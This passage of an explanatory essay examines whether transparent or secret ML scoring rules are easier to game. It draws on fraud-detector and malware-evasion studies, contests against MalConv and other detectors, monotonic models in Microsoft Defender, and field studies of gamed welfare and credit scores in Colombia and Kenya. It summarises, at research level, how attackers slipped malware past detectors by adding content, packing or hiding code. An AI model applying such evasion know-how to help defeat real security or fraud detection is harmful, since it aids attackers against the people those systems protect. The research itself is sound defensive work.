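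When the attacker didn't know the detector, the random forest caught many more disguised frauds than logistic regression, even though the attacker's substitute was also a random forest, which should have made the real one easier to fool. But logistic regression already missed more than half of ordinary frauds. The attack raised its miss rate by about 45 percentage points and the random forest's by almost 60, so the random forest's detection rate fell further but remained higher. This comparison is rough because the ordinary frauds followed different patterns from the disguised ones.

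BankSealer was also at a disadvantage because the researchers tuned the other five detectors but kept the settings that the bank's analysts had chosen for BankSealer, which mostly flagged foreign transfers. These results therefore can't show how much readability mattered. To find out, researchers would have to match the detectors' performance on ordinary fraud before running the attack. None of the fraud or malware studies in this section did that, and none included a monotonic detector.

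Readable detectors also differ widely in the last column. With full knowledge of the detector, the attacker could carry out only 22% of thefts of the two larger sizes against BankSealer, the lowest share for any detector, but nearly all of them against logistic regression. BankSealer may have done well here because it multiplies a transfer's anomaly score by its amount, which moves large transfers up the ranking. That rule is easy to read, but a bank could also apply it to an opaque model's scores. The attacker could still carry out 97% of €2,500 thefts against BankSealer.

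Secrecy mattered for only some detectors. Knowing how the random forest calculated its features didn't consistently help the attacker, who still got between 52% and 65% of thefts past it. The attacker reached 100% only by having the detector itself. Secrecy did almost nothing to protect the logistic regression, since an attacker who knew nothing about it got through at least 98% of the time.

A thief also has to avoid detection repeatedly. The random forest flagged at least one theft from 93% of victims when the thief planned 20 thefts per victim, and from 68% when the thief planned five. For logistic regression, the figures were 0% and 5%, respectively.

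All the transfers date from 2012 to 2015 and come from one bank, and both studies used simulated frauds. The percentages apply to the detectors and attackers of that period, not to current ones.

### Models that recognise people

Some models identify people by how they write or look, so impersonating someone means copying that person's style or appearance. Copying a writing style takes little skill. In *Practical Attacks Against Authorship Recognition Techniques*, Brennan and Greenstadt asked people with no training in the subject to imitate another author. The volunteers spent about 30 to 40 minutes on the task and succeeded between 68% and 91% of the time, depending on the recognition technique. When the volunteers instead tried to hide their own style, the techniques did no better than random guessing.

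The choice of technique clearly mattered, but the experiment wasn't designed to compare readable models with opaque ones. Brennan and Greenstadt's later paper with Sadia Afroz, *Adversarial Stylometry*, described the effect of such writers on existing methods as "devastating". *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment* (2026) revisits that work and suggests that disguising one's style by hand deserves study even if software turns out to do it better.

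An attacker can fool face recognition without resembling the person being impersonated. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Mahmood Sharif and co-authors printed patterned glasses frames that made neural networks identify the wearer as someone else, a mistake a person would not have made. The glasses exploited a quirk of the networks rather than reproducing the other person's face, so the identical-profile argument doesn't apply and a different model might have resisted them. The researchers attacked opaque networks and didn't test an interpretable model.

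### Duplicate screening and identity checks

In his O'Reilly article, Hall suggests counting how many similar records a model has recently received and having a person review suspicious cases. The copied profile doesn't contain this count, so the identical-profile argument doesn't apply. The method should work best when an impostor shares a successful profile and many people submit it, but it won't catch a single careful copy.

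Short, readable scores make duplicates harder to interpret. A score with six yes-or-no features has only 2⁶ = 64 possible profiles, so among 10,000 applicants, an average of about 156 would share each one. Nearly every honest applicant would look like a duplicate. With 30 such features, there are more than a billion profiles, so an exact match would be more suspicious. A lender with a short score could solve this by checking the full application for duplicates instead of just the scored features.

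Duplicate screening would also work poorly against the bank frauds, because each one imitates a different customer's habits. The bank might still connect them if many customers suddenly started paying the same new account. If screening counts copies against an applicant, an attacker could submit many copies of an honest person's profile to get that person refused.

An identity check requires something that the profile doesn't contain, such as a code sent to the customer's phone. Hall recommends this kind of extra authentication before anyone can get a prediction. But in the bank-fraud studies, the thief has already passed the bank's identity checks. Carminati and colleagues describe malware that steals login details from a customer's computer and one-time codes from their phone. Digital signatures are a similar check for software, and criminals have obtained signing certificates by fraud.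 These checks make impersonation harder, but a bank still needs to watch what happens after someone logs in.

An identity check also does not stop people from lying under their own names. A casino guest who pretends to be a big spender can show a genuine passport. The casino's own records of the guest's spending are a better check, because the guest can change them only by spending money.

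## Evasion contests and a deployed antivirus product

In most of the studies so far, the researchers who chose a detector also chose how to attack it. Contests bring in outsiders, who try any attack that might win. A 2019 contest included a network meant to resist content added to a file, and contestants got every test file past it.

### Three detectors against 50 malicious programs

The security company Endgame, now part of Elastic, ran the contest with two partners. Under the rules in Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition*, contestants received 50 malicious Windows programs and the code and weights of three detectors. They earned a point for each detector that a modified program got past, up to a maximum of 150. The modified program also had to behave like the original when the organisers ran it in an isolated test environment.

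The three detectors were MalConv (the network that reads a program's raw bytes), a version of MalConv with no negative weights, and LightGBM boosted trees. About 70 people registered and 11 got past at least one detector, according to MRG Effitas' *Machine learning evasion contest*, an account by one of the organisers. The winner, William Fleshman, scored all 150 points. He has the same name as the lead author of the 2018 paper on non-negative malware detectors. In *Shallow Security*, Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues (2019) report that they also got all 50 programs past all three detectors.

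Ceschin and colleagues first tried simple changes. When they added only random data, the non-negative network resisted evasion better than ordinary MalConv, and the boosted trees resisted it best. Adding large amounts of text from harmless programs made all three significantly less effective.

They also measured how often each detector flagged files from a clean copy of Windows and how often it flagged samples from a public malware archive. UPX is a common packer.

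| Files | MalConv | Non-negative MalConv | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Windows programs | 71.21% | 87.72% | 0% |
| Clean Windows library files | 56.40% | 80.55% | 0% |
| Malware, not packed | 65.35% | 54.77% | 67.23% |
| Malware, packed with UPX | 63.64% | 55.37% | 89.26% |

Among the Windows programs tested, the non-negative network flagged clean ones more often than malware.

The organisers' settings explain part of this. Elastic reports that they adjusted each detector's threshold until it caught all 50 contest programs, so one malicious program that looked harmless could force a very low threshold. The boosted trees did this with a false positive rate below 0.5%, while both networks wrongly flagged more than half of harmless files. Elastic describes none of the three as ready for production. The gap between 87.72% and 71.21% is therefore a poor measure of how much non-negative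 weights reduce a detector's performance.

The low thresholds don't explain why the attacks worked, because a detector that flags almost everything should be harder to evade.

### Why the non-negative network failed

The most likely cause is the network's final layer. The guarantee for non-negative networks assumes a single output that measures evidence of malice. Ceschin and colleagues describe the contest network as having one output for each class, followed by a softmax, a function that turns the outputs into probabilities. If m is the malicious output and h is the harmless output, the probability of malware is

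e^m / (e^m + e^h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(m − h)).

Only the difference m − h affects the result. With non-negative weights, adding content can never lower m, but it can raise h, and if h rises more than m, the probability of malware falls.

A network with two outputs can compute m = 3a and h = b without any negative weights. The softmax then depends on m − h, which is the score 3a − b from the earlier worked example, so an attacker could again fool the network by adding clean traits.

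Fleshman and colleagues had warned about this in 2018. They cited Chorowski and Zurada's proof that a non-negative network with a softmax has an equivalent unconstrained form, and saw little reason to expect the constraint to help such a network. The organisers' code page for Endgame's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition* fits this explanation, because it lists the training objective as PyTorch's standard cross-entropy loss, which applies a softmax across separate class outputs.

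The attacks with added text also support this explanation, since additions alone can't lower a correctly built non-negative score. MalConv's padding flaw could also have contributed, but very few files evaded detection because of it in Fleshman and colleagues' tests. Neither the organisers nor Ceschin and colleagues report retraining the network with a single output, which would have tested the explanation directly.

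The attack that earned all 150 points also made changes that the guarantee doesn't cover. Ceschin and colleagues placed each malicious program inside a new, ordinary-looking one and added content from harmless Windows files. In one example, the non-negative network went from 75% confidence that a program was malicious to 99% confidence that it was harmless. It had only 73% confidence that the genuine Windows file used for the added content was harmless. Repackaging a program changes its existing content, so a correctly built monotonic network might have failed too.

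Traditional antivirus signatures, a much older method, were more resistant to additions. MRG Effitas found that they still caught most files with extra data at the end. A signature is readable because it flags any file that contains a known malicious pattern. It is also monotonic, since adding data doesn't remove the pattern. But a packer can hide the pattern, and MRG Effitas describes packing as the leading way to get past signatures.

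Ceschin and colleagues beat the non-negative network, but they still recommend detectors that look for the presence of malicious features instead of their frequency. This is close to the idea behind monotonic detection.

### Later contests

*The Robust Malware Detection Challenge and Greedy Random Accelerated Multi-Bit Search* (Verwer, Nadeem and colleagues, 2020) describes another contest. Each program was represented by 22,761 yes-or-no features, which recorded whether it used particular Windows functions. Attackers could switch features on but not off, and this was enough to cut an ordinary neural network's detection rate to below 10%.

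These rules match the monotonicity guarantee exactly. A correctly built monotonic network would have kept catching every malicious program it caught before the attack, but it might still have lost the contest because it was less accurate to begin with. The defence that tied for first place used adversarial training, which offers no such guarantee.

Nine teams took part, and none knew which attacks or defences it would face. Verwer and colleagues found that attacks built against one defence tended not to work on others. Even an attacker who knew the type of defence did much worse without access to the exact model. Secrecy gave some protection here, but the attackers couldn't query their targets first.

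The organisers of the 2019 contest added a defence track in 2020. CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020) reports only two valid entries. Attackers received the organisers' boosted trees but could only query the two submitted detectors.

The winning defence, PEberus, came from a team at the Technical University of Braunschweig. It combined several classifiers, one of them monotonic, with other protections, including one that tracked earlier submissions. According to the team's paper, *Against All Odds* (2020), PEberus resisted several kinds of attack by independent contestants. Attacks that added harmless content failed, but those that hid the malicious program succeeded.

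A monotonic model should produce this pattern, but other parts of PEberus may also have stopped the additions, and the team didn't test the monotonic part alone. PEberus didn't stop the best attackers. SECRET (2021), a Brazilian research team that includes Ceschin and Botacin, reports that it got every program past all three detectors in 2020 by hiding the malicious code.

SECRET also entered a detector in the 2021 contest, and its result shows that a low count of evasions can be misleading. In the interim results, attackers had got 162 files past its random forest, compared with between 193 and 1,840 for each of the other five entries. The detector had no monotonic constraint, but its designers had tuned it to flag as much as possible. In their own tests, it had a low false positive rate only on programs from a clean copy of Windows, and it flagged almost everything else.

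The rules capped false positives at 1%, but SECRET considered the organisers' set of harmless files too limited to represent those on a real computer. A fair contest would need a more varied set, because otherwise a detector can win by blocking programs that people need.

Adding data still worked against some entries. SECRET often got past one detector, which seemed to read raw bytes, by adding random data. Four years later, *ByteShield* (2025) still described such detectors as vulnerable to a few hundred added bytes.

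### Monotonic models in Microsoft Defender

Microsoft has used monotonic models in its antivirus product, Defender, which protects real computers, unlike the contest detectors. It introduced the first of these models in late 2018, after its staff read Incer and colleagues' study. Geoff McDonald and Taylor Spangler described the models in a Microsoft blog post.

The first models were logistic regressions, which are among the easier models to read because they give each feature one weight. Microsoft illustrates the monotonic constraint by comparing a logistic regression that has it with an ordinary one. The constrained model ignores any feature that would count in a file's favour. Both models have the same simple form, so readability can't explain a difference between them.

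Microsoft acknowledges that its monotonic models detect less malware overall than its ordinary models, so it runs both kinds together. At the time of the post, it had three monotonic models. One of them blocked malware that would otherwise have got through on an average of 200,000 devices a month.

That figure is Microsoft's own, and the post doesn't include the number of harmless programs the model blocked. The figure also counts devices, so a few widespread malicious programs could account for much of the total. Most importantly, almost any extra detector will catch something the existing ones miss. To measure the benefit of monotonicity, Microsoft would have to add an ordinary logistic regression in the same position, allow it the same number of false alarms, and compare what each model blocked.

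Defender's resistance to evasion also depends on how it combines its models. Incer and colleagues flagged a program if either of their two detectors did, so clean features could never cancel the monotonic detector's alarm. Microsoft uses stacking, in which another model learns how to combine the individual scores, and this doesn't automatically preserve the guarantee.

Suppose the final score is the average of a monotonic and an ordinary score, and Defender blocks anything that reaches 0.6. A malicious file with a monotonic score of 0.8 and an ordinary score of 0.6 averages 0.7, so Defender blocks it. If the attacker adds clean features that lower the ordinary score to 0.2, the average drops to 0.5 and the file gets through, even though its monotonic score is still 0.8. Microsoft's count of unique blocks suggests that a monotonic model can sometimes override the others, but the company doesn't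 say whether it always can.

Secrecy also protects Defender's models. They run on Microsoft's servers, which receive a description of each suspicious file. Attackers can't test their malware against a private copy, as they can with some antivirus products, so they have to query the live service, where Microsoft can watch them. The company's results therefore reflect this monitoring as well as the monotonic constraint.

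Another Microsoft overview lists "adversary-hardened monotonic models" among Defender's cloud defences. It is undated but may come from about the same period as the blog post, since both call the product Microsoft Defender ATP. It doesn't show whether Defender still uses monotonic models in 2026.

### Ransomware with a trusted signature

Microsoft's main example is LockerGoga, ransomware that appeared in early 2019 and hit industrial companies. Attackers who had broken into a company's network used it to encrypt large amounts of data and demand payment. One variant had a valid digital signature, with a certificate backed by an authority that Windows trusts. Microsoft says criminals often get such certificates by impersonating legitimate businesses.

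Digital signatures are more common on clean programs, so an ordinary detector may learn to treat signed programs as safer. Microsoft's monotonic models ignore signatures, so signing a malicious program doesn't lower its malware score.

The detector in Incer and colleagues' study was also monotonic, but it counted the lack of a trusted signature as suspicious, on the assumption that attackers could remove a signature but not obtain a trusted one. Suppose such a detector flags programs that score 5 or more, and a malicious program scores 7, including 3 points for having no trusted signature. An attacker who obtains a trusted signature cuts the score to 4 and escapes detection. The detector is still monotonic, but it fails because its assumption about what attackers can change is wrong.

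LockerGoga might not have escaped detection that way. Incer and colleagues trusted only well-known signers with a clean record, so a certificate that criminals obtained in a small business's name would probably not have qualified. Malware signed with a key stolen from a large software company could have escaped, at least until the researchers updated their list.

Ignoring signatures avoids this risk but may cause more false alarms, because the model can't count a well-known company's signature in favor of an unusual but legitimate program. Microsoft argues that its monotonic models can catch signed malware that would otherwise go undetected, but it doesn't publish the scores that its ordinary and monotonic models gave LockerGoga.

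## Field studies of people gaming a disclosed scoring rule

Microsoft can watch for attackers who probe Defender because the models run on its own servers. A bank or welfare office that publishes its scoring rule can't see people testing it, because they can work out on their own which changes would help them. Two large field studies, in Colombia and Kenya, measured what happened when people knew the rule. Both compared a known rule with a hidden one rather than a readable model with an opaque one, so they offer only indirect evidence about readable models.

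### When faking is worth the cost

Researchers call this problem strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) presents the basic model, in which the designer first publishes a rule f. A person with features x can then switch to features y at a cost c(x, y), and does so only if the gain is larger than the cost. Acceptance counts as 1 and rejection as −1, so a rejected person will switch to get accepted if the cost is less than 2. The designer wants f to give the altered features the verdict that is right for the person's original features.

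The number of books in a home predicts how well a child will do at school, for example, but parents who learn that a school counts books when deciding admissions can fill the attic with books nobody reads.

Suppose a bank wants to lend to people with an honest score of at least 50. Faking costs €20 a point and a loan is worth €210 to an applicant, so applicants will fake up to 10 points. If the bank sets the threshold at 50, everyone with an honest score of 40 or more can get a loan. If it plans for the faking and sets the threshold at 60, only people with an honest score of at least 50 can reach it. The last column of the table shows what happens if the bank keeps the threshold of 60 secret and applicants believe it is 58.

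| Honest score | Threshold 50, disclosed | Threshold 60, disclosed | Threshold 60, secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | Fakes 5 points, approved | Would need 15 points, refused | Would need 13 points, refused |
| 52 | Approved | Fakes 8 points, approved | Fakes 6 points, refused |
| 59 | Approved | Fakes 1 point, approved | Fakes nothing, refused |
| 65 | Approved | Approved | Approved |

The disclosed threshold of 60 leads to the right decision every time, but it forces good applicants to pay for faking. Someone with an honest score of 52 who refuses to fake doesn't get a loan. The threshold also works only if faking costs everyone the same. Someone who can fake for €10 a point can add 20 points, and so qualifies with an honest score of 40.

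Hardt and colleagues showed that a designer can efficiently learn a nearly optimal rule when the cost of changing x to y is "separable", meaning that c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)} for some functions c₁ and c₂. Buying books fits this form, because going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of the 50 extra books. For general costs, even approximating the best rule is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient method is guaranteed to find even a rule that small adjustments can't improve.

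*Linear Models are Robust Optimal Under Strategic Behavior* proves that for any non-linear rule, some linear rule has a worst-case guarantee at least as good. Linear rules with few features are easy to read, so the result gives some support to readable models. But the theorem shows only that a good linear rule exists. Finding the best one is generally NP-hard, and the linear rule that ordinary training produces may be very easy to game.

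### When hiding the rule backfires

Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution" because rules leak and outsiders can infer them from decisions, though they accept that some problems may require secrecy. Ordinary applicants can't run the automated queries that attackers use to copy a model, but they can compare their results with friends'.

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, studied a company that keeps its rule secret but plans for gaming as if people knew it. People instead estimate the rule from past decisions and game their estimate. Ghalme and colleagues define the "price of opacity" as the error rate with the rule hidden minus the error rate with it disclosed. If the price is positive, the company would make fewer errors by disclosing the rule.

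In the last column of the bank table, applicants are wrong about the threshold by two points, so the real and imagined rules disagree only about scores of 58 and 59. Yet the bank refuses everyone with an honest score from 50 to 59. Those below 58 fake just enough to reach the wrong target, and those at 58 or 59 don't fake because they think they are safe. Ghalme and colleagues call the whole group from 50 to 59 the enlargement set. They prove that its members always lose from secrecy, since each would have been accepted under a disclosed rule.

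Whether the bank loses depends on how many of those people it should have accepted. Let E be the share of people in the enlargement set, whose verdicts change under secrecy, and let e be the error rate of the disclosed rule. Secrecy can correct the verdicts of at most a share e of people, because the disclosed rule was already right about the rest, so it must make the verdicts wrong for at least E − e. The net increase in the error rate, called the price of opacity, is therefore at least E − 2e, which is positive whenever E is more than twice e. If the disclosed rule is wrong about 4% of people and secrecy changes the verdict for 10%, secrecy raises the error rate by at least 2 percentage points.

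Secrecy can also help. Suppose the bank had not planned for gaming and had kept its threshold at 50, while applicants believed it was 48. Unqualified people would fake their way to 48 and be rejected, and the bank would get every decision right without anyone qualified having to fake. But if applicants believed the threshold was 52, someone with an honest score of 45 would fake seven points and get the loan.

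These results assume that gaming never makes anyone a better borrower and that the company can't predict what people will believe. If it can, it can plan for those beliefs. In experiments with a large set of loan requests, Ghalme and colleagues found that the "price of opacity", the extra prediction error caused by keeping the rule secret, can be quite large. Secrecy most harmed applicants with few social connections, who had fewer examples to learn from.

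### Welfare scores in Colombia

In the 1990s, Colombia began using a points score to decide who could get welfare benefits. Each family received a score from 0 (poorest) to 100, calculated from about 24 questions on subjects such as housing, utilities, education and income. In towns and cities, a score of 47 or less made a family eligible for subsidised health insurance. The central government wrote the questionnaire and the scoring program, but municipal officials organised the interviews and entered the answers.

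In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) analysed the records of about 18 million people interviewed in urban areas between 1994 and 2003. Sometime after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal administrators in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, far more families scored just below 47 than just above it, and the gap widened over the following years. Before 1998, the researchers couldn't distinguish any gap from zero.

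They checked several innocent explanations. The formula doesn't naturally produce more scores just below 47. Separate household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody had a reason to lie, showed no jump at the threshold, as they might have if the 1999 recession had made more families poor. Municipalities also hadn't moved on to interviewing poorer neighbourhoods.

The records contain more direct signs of fraud. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day. Their records all showed a score of 31, the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry worker. Across the country, Camacho and Conover found about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 91% had been interviewed after 1997, and 97% scored below the threshold, compared with about half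 the people in the 1993 survey.

When the researchers recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, most matched the recorded scores. So cheaters had usually changed the answers and let the program calculate a lower score, which is easier for someone who knows how many points each answer is worth.

Camacho and Conover estimate that about three million people had their scores changed, equal to roughly a third of the number who should have qualified. The cost was about 7% of the national health and social security budget. They call this a "back of the envelope" calculation. Some of the people who gained may also have been in real need, in which case their original scores were wrong.

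Local politicians were probably responsible for much of the fraud. The jump at the threshold was larger where elections for mayor were more competitive, but only in the six months before an election. It also seemed to be smaller in areas with more newspaper readers or many community organisations. According to anecdotes, some families hid their belongings too, but families acting separately can't explain 45,000 matching records.

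This is strong evidence that disclosure can make fraud worse, but weaker evidence about how much. The whole country learned the formula at about the same time, so there were no municipalities without it to compare against. Families were also starting to understand that they needed a low score, not just an interview, which gave politicians another reason to lower scores.

The officials already had the scoring program before 1997, so they could have searched for low-scoring answers by trial and error. The data show no sign that they did so on a large scale. Publishing a formula may therefore increase gaming even when people could have worked it out, because it saves them the effort.

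It also mattered that the government gave the formula to the people who entered the data, because they, unlike people with a SCHUFA score, could change an answer with almost no effort. Colombia responded in 2003 with a new questionnaire, a secret formula, and limits on interviews before elections. Camacho and Conover cite a later study that found individuals manipulated the new system too.

### Paying phone users in Kenya

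The Kenyan study is an experiment, so it gives a cleaner measure of the effect of disclosure. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded their phone use. The app imitated those of digital lenders, which use customers' calls, texts and other phone behaviour to decide whether to offer them small loans. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid participants according to what the app predicted about them.

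The researchers first measured how hard each behaviour was to fake. In some weeks, participants received a fixed payment and used their phones as usual. In other weeks, the researchers offered them a randomly chosen amount for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call.

The researchers assumed that each extra step away from a person's normal behaviour costs more than the last. If someone normally makes x₀ calls a week, making x calls costs ½c(x − x₀)², where c measures how hard calls are to fake. When a rule pays β for each call, the person's best response is

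x = x₀ + β/c.

The estimate of c was about 0.035 for sending texts and 0.48 for making calls. By this formula, paying one US cent per text would add about 29 texts a week, while paying one cent per call would add about two calls. Incoming calls and texts were harder to fake than outgoing ones. The most able tenth of people found it at least twice as easy to change their behaviour as the least able tenth.

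Those differences between people cause most of the loss in predictive accuracy. If everyone faked the same number of calls, the designer could subtract that number, as the bank in the earlier example added ten points to its threshold.

The researchers then trained two kinds of scoring rule. For the ordinary kind, they assumed that people would keep behaving normally. For the manipulation-aware kind, they used the formula above to predict how people would respond to each possible set of weights, and chose the weights that would predict best after that response. To predict income, the ordinary rule added 0.625 cents for each outgoing call, subtracted 0.395 cents for each outgoing text and added 0.065 cents for each incoming text. The manipulation-aware rule cut the penalty for outgoing texts to 0.107 cents and replaced incoming texts with evening texts. The smaller penalty also means that each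 faked outgoing text changes the score less.

In the final stage, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if it predicted that they were, for example, high earners. Some participants saw only that offer, while others also saw the exact formula and a calculator that showed what different behaviour would earn them. The table shows the typical error in the payments, averaged over several such characteristics.

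| Rule | Undisclosed | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Manipulation-aware | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23%. Switching from a secret ordinary rule to a disclosed manipulation-aware one would raise error by only 9.3%. Planning for manipulation therefore removed a little over half of the increase in error from disclosure, though the margin of error on that share is wide. When the rules stayed secret, the two kinds performed about equally well.

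Secrecy worked in this experiment because participants guessed the rule wrong. People who wanted to look like high earners but didn't know the rule tended to make fewer calls and send more texts, the opposite of what it rewarded. Across all targets, 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the rewarded direction when the rule was secret, compared with 75.4% when it was disclosed. Many of the individual estimates are too imprecise to rely on.

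Even when they had the formula, participants gamed the ordinary rule much less effectively than the researchers' model had predicted. The actual error was $4.64, compared with a predicted $7.78. For the manipulation-aware rule, the predicted error of $4.02 was close to the actual one.

These percentages may not apply to a real lender. The rules were poor predictors, since ordinary phone behaviour explained less than 3% of the differences in income, and the errors were about as large as the average payment. Each challenge lasted a week, which left little time for tricks to spread. The researchers also made sure nobody faced a secret rule after seeing the disclosed one for the same target, so the experiment provides little evidence about how long a rule would stay secret.

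All the rules were linear and used at most three behaviours so that participants could understand them on a small screen. The hidden rules were as simple as the disclosed ones, so the results can't show whether a complex model would have been harder to game.

The cost estimates suggest one disadvantage of readable rules. Simple behaviours, such as the number of texts sent, were easier to fake than complicated ones, such as how much that number varied from day to day, and a designer who wants a rule that people can follow will tend to choose simple ones. But to plan for manipulation, a designer needs to know which behaviours the model rewards and how much, and a short linear rule makes that easy to see.

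The usual alternative is to keep retraining the model on new data. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this with a linear rule that had an error of 0.25 on its training data but about 4,200 once people responded to it. Retraining made the rule alternate between relying heavily on an easily faked feature and almost ignoring it. Every version was accurate on the latest data but failed in use. The manipulation-aware rule had a higher error in training, 7.27, but its error in use was only 6.86.

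Few lenders could run an experiment like this on their customers, so in a 2026 online appendix Björkegren and colleagues tried estimating the costs from survey questions about how people would respond to payments. For the income rule, their model predicts an error after the rule is disclosed of $3.88 with ordinary training, $3.64 with the survey's cost estimates and $3.59 with the experiment's. They didn't test the survey-based rule by paying people.

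### Faking and real improvement in credit scoring

Digital lenders keep their formulas secret, and people game them anyway. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2015 Bloomberg report on a fraudster who spent several months studying one lender's approvals. He used 30 SIM cards to create different patterns of phone use, worked out what the lender rewarded, took $30,000 in a single day and disappeared. Most borrowers would never go to that trouble, so secrecy may stop casual gaming while leaving a lender exposed to the people who can do the most damage.

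Other responses are harder to classify as gaming or real improvement. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, one of the five most common reasons people gave for saving in mobile money accounts was to qualify for larger digital loans. These savers may really become safer borrowers if they keep the savings, but withdrawing the money as soon as the loan arrives would mean they had only changed an input to the score.

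A change is an improvement rather than faking if it affects the outcome that the score is supposed to predict. Paying off a debt can make someone more likely to repay the next loan. Ghalme and colleagues give holding several credit cards as an example of faking, since it can raise a score without changing the borrower's chances of repaying. In the models described so far, every change counts as faking, because the right verdict depends only on the person's original features. These models therefore leave out a possible benefit of disclosure, which is that people can only work on the right things if they know what those are.

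*Designing Evaluation Rules That Are Robust to Strategic Behavior* models people who divide their effort between useful work and gaming, much as a student can study or cheat. It identifies when a rule can lead them to choose useful work, and shows that whenever any reasonable rule can do so, a simple linear one can too. This is another theoretical point in favour of simple models, though only where some rule would work.

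Faking can occasionally help the designer. If the people who find it easiest to change a behaviour are also the ones the designer wants to find, their response makes them easier to identify. The reverse is probably more worrying for a lender, because people in financial trouble may have the strongest reason to improve their score by any means.

People may also react to a question without seeing any formula. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the Kenyan study, describes an Indonesian experiment in which a census asked some households whether they owned a flat-screen television. Asking the question lowered reported ownership in a later survey by 16%, apparently because people wanted to look poorer.

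### The legal dispute over secrecy

Governments and companies often say they must keep scoring rules secret to prevent gaming. NYU Law's *Inner Workings* lists tax audits, counter-terrorism, credit scoring and life insurance among the areas where they make this argument. The law professors Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, call blanket versions of the argument "over-blown". They argue that people can game a rule in only a narrow range of situations, even after substantial disclosure.

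In their analysis, whether people can game a rule depends on how closely the measured features track what the decision-maker cares about, how easily people can change those features, and whether the changes lead to wrong decisions. A rule that rewards paying off debts may resist gaming because paying them off is useful. SCHUFA's points for twenty years at one address may resist it because nobody can acquire them quickly, even though length of residence is only loosely linked to repayment.

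The Colombian score failed on all three counts, at least once officials controlled the answers. Secrecy was only one possible remedy. Having someone outside the municipality check the data would have made the answers harder to change, and could have protected even a published formula from manipulation.

*The Algorithm Game*, by the law professors Jane Bambauer and Tal Zarsky, treats gaming as a series of moves and countermoves between designers and the people they score, which the law can encourage or discourage. On that view, a single decision to publish or hide a formula doesn't end the gaming, because each side will adjust to the other.

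Björkegren and colleagues point out that a company can use the method from Kenya to estimate, before disclosing its rule, how much worse the rule would perform if everyone knew it. The company would pay volunteers to change many different behaviours, without revealing which ones the rule uses, and calculate the drop in performance. A regulator could ask for that estimate when a company claims that it needs secrecy. The estimate would depend on the company's model of how people respond, and in Kenya such a model greatly overestimated the harm from disclosing the ordinary rule.
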